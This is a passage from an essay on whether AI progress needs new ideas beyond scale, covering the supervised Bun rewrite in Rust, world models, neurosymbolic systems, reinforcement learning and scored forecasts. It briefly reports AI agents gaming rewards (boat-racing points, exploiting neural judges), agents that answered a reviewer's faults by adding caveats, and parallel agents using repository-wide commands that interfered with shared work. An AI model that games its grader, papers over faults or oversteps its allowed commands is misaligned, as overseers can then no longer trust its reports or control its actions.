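Even at one mistake per 10,000 lines, a program of that size would contain about 54 mistakes, so the checks mattered a great deal. The old program defined what the new one should do in every case. Bun's tests, which contain about a million assertions, are written in TypeScript, so they could run on either version. The compiler caught many memory errors. At least two further copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code, seeing only the changes and assuming that they were wrong. They caught, for example, a bug that the compiler had missed and that would have freed the same memory twice. Tsui found that models correct errors more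 readily when the errors aren't their own, which suggests why a separate reviewer helps.

Sumner also supervised the work. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tested the approach on three files before starting on all 1,448. About two minutes into the full run, the copies of Claude began to interfere with each other's work by using commands that affected the whole repository, so Sumner had the harness forbid those commands. For most of the 11 days he read the outputs and, when he found a problem, changed the process instead of correcting the code by hand. Willison calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a simple, general harness was enough.

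The amount of supervision was still small for the amount of code, so current models can complete a long task. But Sumner made the decisions that no test could check: to rewrite Bun, to use Rust, to translate everything at once, and to keep the structure of the old program. He describes the choice of a complete rewrite and the method of translation as "the only two big questions". The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had to decide for themselves which approach to pursue and when to abandon it, and they got these decisions wrong.

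## Are new ideas needed beyond scale and simple devices?

Developers may be able to train agents to choose better approaches and drop bad ones, just as they have trained away many earlier weaknesses. But several well-known researchers think language models lack something that more training and better harnesses won't provide, and some of them have left large AI companies to look for it.

People who think new ideas are needed don't agree on what is missing. It might be a new *architecture*, a different design for the network. It might be a new way of learning, which could keep the same network but change what it learns from. Or it might be a theory of reasoning that engineers could use to work out which mistakes to expect and what error correction to build, as they could with von Neumann's theory for vacuum tubes. An argument for one of these is seldom an argument for the others. For example,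 if the problem is that models learn only from what people have written, a new architecture trained on the same text would have it too.

Surveys blur these distinctions. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked 475 AI researchers whether adding computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI, and 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely, according to TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*. Most respondents therefore doubt pure scaling, but the result doesn't show how many also doubt that adding reinforcement learning, inference compute and a harness would be enough, or what they would build instead.

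### A network that models the world

LeCun's proposal for a new architecture starts from the premise that an agent can plan only if it can predict what its actions will do. A language model learns to predict text, which describes the effects of actions only incompletely. The model also has to predict every word, although much of the exact wording is unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun therefore wants a network that learns largely by observing the world, predicts only what matters about it, and uses those predictions to choose its next action. This reasoning doesn't depend on his argument that errors multiply.

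He calls the design the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a network that compresses its input into a more abstract form and makes predictions in that form, instead of predicting each word or pixel. If a glass falls off a table in a video, the network should predict that the glass will break, but it needn't predict where each splinter will land. A second system would take actions, learn from the results and apply the lessons in new situations.

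The predicting part is called a *world model*, and an agent can use one to simulate an action before taking it. The hotel's agent might predict that deleting the table of reservations would leave guests without rooms. In the horizon formula, this would help most with mistakes that nobody can undo, because those can only be caught beforehand.

A robot running V-JEPA 2, Meta's version of the design, learned to move objects it had never seen. But so far, this kind of planning works only on fairly short and specific tasks. Language models may also be able to have world models. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and found that the network's internal activity represented the board. Other researchers trained transformers to predict driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but found that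 the networks' internal map of the city was full of impossible routes. One possible reason for the difference is that a list of Othello moves determines the whole position, while a set of driving directions reveals only one route.

World models would need scaling as well. Oliver Cameron, whose start-up builds them, told the publication Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. The footage they learn from is harder to collect than text, so companies pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue his approach and has no plans yet to earn revenue.

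### Adding symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised reliance on scale for longer than almost anyone. In a 2025 essay for Fortune, he wrote that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into an approach he had long thought unlikely to succeed. He favours *neurosymbolic* systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules and concepts that a program can manipulate.

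Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs the start-up Unreasonable Labs, made a version of the argument to Transformer. He compared a trained language model to a very dense net. More data and parameters make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain. In his view, people get beyond what they already know by revising a web of concepts, which is perhaps how someone first came up with numbers or entropy. A model's parameters stop changing after training, so Cao thinks it can only recombine what it has stored. He concludes that genuinely new ideas require a symbolic part that can keep growing.

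It is doubtful that fixed parameters prevent a model from having new ideas, because a model also computes with the text it writes. It can record a new concept there and use it later. As an early demonstration, Cao's company offers a strong, light and flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing, which its system proposed to an engineer. When two journalists from Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar, and scientists have been publishing papers about such structures for decades.

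A weaker form of the neurosymbolic idea, in which a language model hands part of the job to a system that follows exact rules, has already done well. AlphaProof combined a language model with the proof checker Lean, and some coding agents run the programs they write to see what happens. Marcus could fairly count these as successes. But developers built them from existing parts, so they are better evidence that models need tools and checkers than that nobody yet knows what to build.

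### Learning from experience

David Silver led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning until 2026 and was once Sutton's student. Both think intelligence comes from trial and error. Silver has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that aims to build systems that learn without imitating any human data.

The argument for this is that human text contains only what people have found out and written down. Pretraining gives a model that knowledge, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks then improves how the model reasons with it, without teaching it about the world from scratch. AlphaZero, which Silver's team built in 2017, learned chess without seeing any human games and beat Stockfish, the program that grandmasters train against. The same algorithm also mastered other games. A system that learned everything this way wouldn't be limited by what people know, so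 it might surpass them at almost anything.

However, AlphaZero's success depended on the game. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI scaling myths*, on the website AI as Normal Technology, point out that Go is a completely self-contained environment. The rules are exact, and a computer can play any number of games. Nobody disputes who won, so in the terms used for checkers, t is 1 and f is 0. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few other kinds of work to allow so much improvement through self-play, although they think writing code might. Running a hotel's booking system for a year has no final score, and a badly chosen score can be worse than none. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting them and never finished the race.

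Learning from experience can also be very slow. As a teenager, the Transformer journalist needed 50 hours of supervised driving before she could get a licence in Florida. At 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles, over 100,000 times as many, plus billions in simulation, and they still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason. The comparison exaggerates how much faster she learned, because she had already been watching cars for 15 years and doesn't have to drive in every condition that a fleet meets. Even so, nobody could give an agent 100,000 years of practice at one hotel to match a person's one year.

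### Why do people need so few examples?

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025), he told Patel that the most fundamental fact about current models is that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

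He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every programming problem they can find and then generate more. He suspects that developers also choose training data by looking at the tests they want models to do well on. That would explain why models impress people more on benchmarks than at work.

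He then argues that models need a better way of learning. People learn many skills reliably from few examples. Evolution may have supplied most of what we need for seeing and walking, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are too recent for that, and people learn them quickly too. So people must have a better general method of learning, and since brains have it, a machine could too.

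The appeal to mathematics is the weakest step, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for language and finding their way around. Sutskever also allows that neurons may do more computing than researchers think, in which case more compute would be part of the answer. He has opinions about a better method, but told Patel that circumstances make it hard to discuss them in detail, so outsiders can't assess them.

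He was more open about one ingredient, the *value function*, which estimates during a task how well it is going. In the usual reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of actions before anyone grades the result, and the same grade then applies to every action. A chess player who loses a rook doesn't have to finish the game to know that something went wrong. Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s how a program can learn such estimates. After each step it calculates

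r + V(after) − V(before)

where r is any reward received at that step and V is the estimated value of the position. If losing the rook cuts the chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.2, the result is −0.4, and the program can blame the move at once.

On a long task, a value function would also be a form of error correction. Gai's team used this kind of estimate in the harness that let a small network undo bad steps. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment might have dropped their approach if they had been able to tell after a day that it wasn't working. Reliable estimates are hard to learn for work that nobody can grade, and DeepSeek avoided neural judges when training R1 because models learn to exploit them. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks developers could get the same results more slowly without them.

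Sutskever calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and says the field is now returning to research with much bigger computers. He expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not to transform everything. He says new ideas don't need the largest computers, and no experiment in the paper that introduced the transformer used more than 64 GPUs. Sutskever has a financial interest in this view, since his company had raised $3 billion, far less than its rivals.

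### Is learning on the job an engineering problem?

Sutskever also thinks that people have misunderstood what to aim for. Humans start a job with some basic skills and learn the rest at work, which researchers call *continual learning*, so they aren't general intelligences in the sense of already being able to do every job. He imagines releasing an AI like a brilliant 15-year-old, which would then learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

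A language model can't do this at present, because developers freeze its parameters before customers use it. The hotel's agent can read a note saying that the day of departure doesn't count as a night, but next month it can use that note only if somebody has kept it and the harness includes it in the model's input. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, so a large stock of slowly acquired skills doesn't qualify.

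Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued over whether continual learning needs a new idea. Some agree with the researcher Steven Byrnes that training can't turn a system that learned by imitation into one that keeps learning. Others reply that models already update their parameters throughout reinforcement learning, and that developers stop the updates mostly for practical reasons. If a model kept learning on the job, each customer would end up with a separate copy, and each copy would have to start again whenever the developer released a better model, which now happens every few months. These readers expect companies to work seriously on continual learning once scaling stops being worthwhile.

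One reader points out that learning after release must be fast enough to be useful. If a person has to see a task done five to ten times, and a model learns a hundred times more slowly, the model's employer would have to demonstrate the task 500 to 1,000 times. So the model must be able to learn from few examples as well as change its parameters after release. Sutskever thinks current models lack the ability to learn from few examples.

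In many jobs, notes and summaries may be a good enough substitute for long-term memory. One reply to *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) compares a language model to a genius who can't form new memories or stay on task, and who would be nearly useless alone. The writer expects that adding the missing functions around the model would soon produce human-level AI, even if the model never improved. Results on ARC-AGI-3 lend this some support, because just preserving a model's earlier reasoning raised its score a lot.

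### Is the right harness itself a scientific discovery?

That reply works only if developers know what to add. A popular counter-argument on internet forums is that they don't. Its proponents accept that a clever enough harness could probably supply whatever language models lack. But the obvious harness was AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that ran GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own tasks, and it accomplished little. To design a less obvious one on purpose, they argue, engineers would have to understand how reasoning works, and nobody does. They conclude that developers are more likely to stumble on advanced AI by tinkering with networks than to build such a harness.

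This is a case for new theory, and the experiments on harnesses give it some support. On ProgramBench, subagents with general roles that sounded sensible lowered the scores. In the NeurIPS experiment, a reviewer found the faults in the papers, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Engineers know how many votes it takes to remove random errors, but they have no comparable rule for handling errors that every copy of a model shares, or for deciding when to abandon a plan.

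AutoGPT's failure is weak evidence that new ideas are needed. Its loop was similar to the one in mini-SWE-agent, which now fixes most of the bugs in a standard benchmark using better models. An obvious harness that failed with GPT-4 may therefore work with a later model, without anyone discovering a new theory.

Ruthenis concluded from AutoGPT instead that language models lack even the beginnings of real autonomy. If they had any, he wrote, even that crude set-up would have brought it out, so the need for ever more elaborate support shows that they have none. This doesn't follow either, because a model can have an ability that a poor harness hides. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI changed two settings.

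### The case for carrying on

Sutton's bitter lesson applies to harnesses as much as to chess programs. People build their understanding of a task into the software around a model, get a quick improvement, and then find that a newer model does as well without it. Elaborate harnesses have lost most of their advantage in bug fixing, Harness-Zero trained the behaviour of three specialised harnesses into a small model, and strong models can write harnesses for weaker ones. A theory of error correction might likewise be overtaken by models that learned to correct errors without it. But Silver can appeal to the same lesson, because the text used in pretraining is also human knowledge.

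Advocates of scaling also point to the obstacles that models have already overcome. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer in 2024 that there are arguments against scaling at every stage, TIME reported. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* jokes about a sceptic who says that language models will never solve some task, hears that they have, and names another. A reply to Ruthenis challenges doubters to create a benchmark that models can't master without a crucial new idea, and says that people keep trying and models keep mastering the benchmarks.

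*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* then defends the sceptic with an analogy to sorting lists. A simple method, which inserts each item into its correct place, takes roughly N² operations for N items, while a better one takes about N log₂ N. The simple method can sort a list of any length, so anyone who says it can't sort a million items is wrong. But it needs about 50,000 times as many operations as the better method for a million items, and about 33 million times as many for a billion. Language models may be similar, able in principle to learn any task but too inefficient to learn them all affordably. If so, they may learn each task on the sceptic's list, and the sceptic may still be right that progress will stall.

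The inefficiency of current methods matters less if they keep improving in small steps. Ruthenis thinks that important technologies usually come from outside the leading approach, just as aeroplanes didn't come from improving carriages. One of his critics responds by pointing to a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants cut the training time to a fifteenth by combining 21 innovations, which touched almost every part of the method. On average, each had to speed up training by only about 14 per cent. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI similarly told TIME that each tenfold increase in scale requires different innovations, but that this doesn't mean progress will slow.

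People who expect current methods to succeed usually expect those methods to change. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in an interview reported by Transformer in July 2026 that existing techniques might scale up to AGI "with some innovation". He put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at about 50 per cent, but even if none are, he wasn't predicting that scale alone would be enough. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures.

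### Were reasoning models the new idea?

The arrival of reasoning models is the best test so far of whether scaling needs new ideas, and each camp cites it as support for its view. In November 2024, news reports described trouble with the next models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and industry opinion turned abruptly against larger pretraining, as Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor recount in *Is AI progress slowing down?* A month later, Willison (2024) summed up the new consensus by saying that model scaling was dead and inference scaling was taking its place.

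Pretraining alone had not produced good reasoning, and developers had to change the method to get it, which counts against the claim that larger pretraining is enough. But the change differed from most of what critics had proposed. R1-Zero used an ordinary transformer, so it didn't support LeCun's view, and it had no symbolic component of the kind Cao wants. It didn't come from a theory of reasoning either, since nobody designed the habit of re-checking that emerged in training. The result fits Silver's view best, because the model learned by trial and error, though only after reading an enormous amount of human text.

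Reasoning models were therefore a new way of learning, but a modest one that a few companies could copy within months and then scale up. They are evidence that scaling sometimes needs new ideas, and that an idea can be very useful without being deep. Even if critics are right that the next advance requires a new idea, it may still come as soon as expected.

### What did each side predict?

In *AI scaling myths* (June 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor saw virtually no chance that scaling alone would lead to AGI. They thought developers might have a couple of tenfold increases in scale left, or none. Among their reasons were that a lower loss doesn't necessarily bring new abilities and that good data is scarce. Most of YouTube's 150 billion minutes of video, for example, has no usable speech. Even if people talked all the way through, at 200 tokens a minute it would come to 30 trillion tokens, twice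 what Llama 3 used.

Events soon seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor, when GPT-4.5 disappointed and OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute. But the pretraining figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that developers weren't done scaling up pretraining, if the steep recent fall in loss is real. Two of their other judgements now look weaker. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond what their training data contains, partly because models did poorly on tests of unfamiliar tasks, but models have since improved enormously on ARC-AGI. They also wrote that capability was no longer the barrier to adoption, though in programming it plainly was. Willison wrote in January 2026 that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had crossed a threshold the previous November that put many harder coding problems within reach. *November Inflection* (2026) attributes the change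 to the model together with the Claude Code harness, and its author hasn't written a line of code by hand since late 2025.

Their main claim survives, but it was a safe one. Developers have never relied on scaling alone, so nothing they achieve can refute it.

Ruthenis made riskier predictions in March 2025. He expected that no known line of progress would lead to AGI and that language models would remain tools.

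| Ruthenis's forecast | What had happened by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 | GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding, on less training compute |
| Models will probably beat the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | They mastered its hardest problems in September 2026 |
| Software agents break down once the code becomes complex enough | Agents translated the whole of Bun, with a programmer supervising |
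| Reinforcement learning won't carry over far beyond tasks that are easy to check | Models are still weaker at tasks that need judgment |
| Other views will lose support by the end of 2025 | Many experts came to expect much faster progress in early 2026 |

Ruthenis was wrong about coding. Willison, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, attributes the improvement to a year of reinforcement learning on code, which suits the method because a program either works or doesn't. Ruthenis had predicted that this training would make models reliable in some fixed settings, but not how large those settings would be. He was slightly too optimistic about the date for mathematics. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared the benchmark's hardest tier saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* His forecast about GPT-5 is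 hard to score because he had in mind a much larger model than the one OpenAI released.

The prediction about tasks that are hard to check matters most for error correction, and it has held up best. METR's results of November 2026 and the rejected NeurIPS papers both fit it. The last row of the table comes from 80,000 Hours, which describes how forecasts that AGI would arrive soon became popular after the first reasoning models, lost favour during 2025 and returned in early 2026, while the models improved steadily throughout.

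Optimists have been wrong too. In May 2022, Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote that the game was over and that everything now depended on scale. Marcus quotes this in Fortune as an example of the industry's overconfidence. De Freitas gave no date, and he listed efficiency and safety among the work remaining, but he can't have expected that developers would soon need a different kind of training to keep up the pace. Another forecast did have a date: AI agents would "join the workforce" in 2025. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, assumes that they didn't, and complains that the next predictions rest on evidence as thin as one person's remark that agents could replace 80 per cent of his call-centre staff.

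The miss was partly a matter of timing, since coding agents improved sharply in the last weeks of that year. Forecasts of fast progress have sometimes been right. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay describing what he expected AI to be like each year up to 2026. Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) found his predictions "frighteningly accurate". People are more likely to look up an old forecast that came true than one that didn't, so a single success is weak evidence that the method works.

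### What would change their minds?

Ruthenis wrote that if models solve mathematics, the rest of his predictions may be invalid. OpenAI's release of October 2026 covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9 per cent, and reviewers haven't confirmed most of the results. This is much closer to solving mathematics than he expected longer reasoning to get, though it doesn't solve it. When a reader asked what else would persuade him, he pointed to a list that another reader summarised as playing Pokémon successfully at the first try, solving coding, or making people unnecessary for decisions. One reader objected that a model that could do all this would practically be AGI already. Someone else defended the list, arguing that models keep passing easier tests without becoming general.

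*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* takes the position most open to refutation, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. AGI's arrival by then would refute it outright. By contrast, Narayanan and Kapoor advise readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* not to change their view of AI because of one product. They applied this to GPT-5, whose poor reception had brought them new supporters. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't specify how many surprising products would justify a change of view.

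Advocates of scaling tend to be vaguer about what would prove them wrong. Amodei remarks that objections have always failed before, but doesn't say what a successful one would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that you can't tell from a trend that it is about to end. Processor speeds and airliner speeds both rose for decades and then stopped, mainly because going faster was no longer worthwhile. Patel is an exception. In 2023 he accepted that the whole approach would be in deep trouble if models couldn't learn from data they had generated themselves. Models have since managed this, at least where there is a way to check the data, which supports the case for scaling.

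In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel proposed revenue as a test that could count against either side. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. If models could do their work, he argued, companies would pay trillions for them, because a copy of a proven model is much less risky than a new employee. He put the AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of that level, and concluded that the models were nowhere near as capable as the people. He also defended critics who move the goalposts, though he admitted that complaints about this are often fair. However, revenue is a slow test of ability, and it also depends on price, regulation and habit.

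Replies to Ruthenis suggest more direct tests, such as having models play unfamiliar games against average people, find and complete jobs on a freelancing site, or enrol at an online university and try to graduate. One objector says such tests are rare because developers can quickly train models to pass a benchmark that is easy to mark, and few people use one that is hard to mark. A METR researcher answers that he would very much like to measure performance on the games and freelance work, but that a degree is harder to measure because it takes people years.
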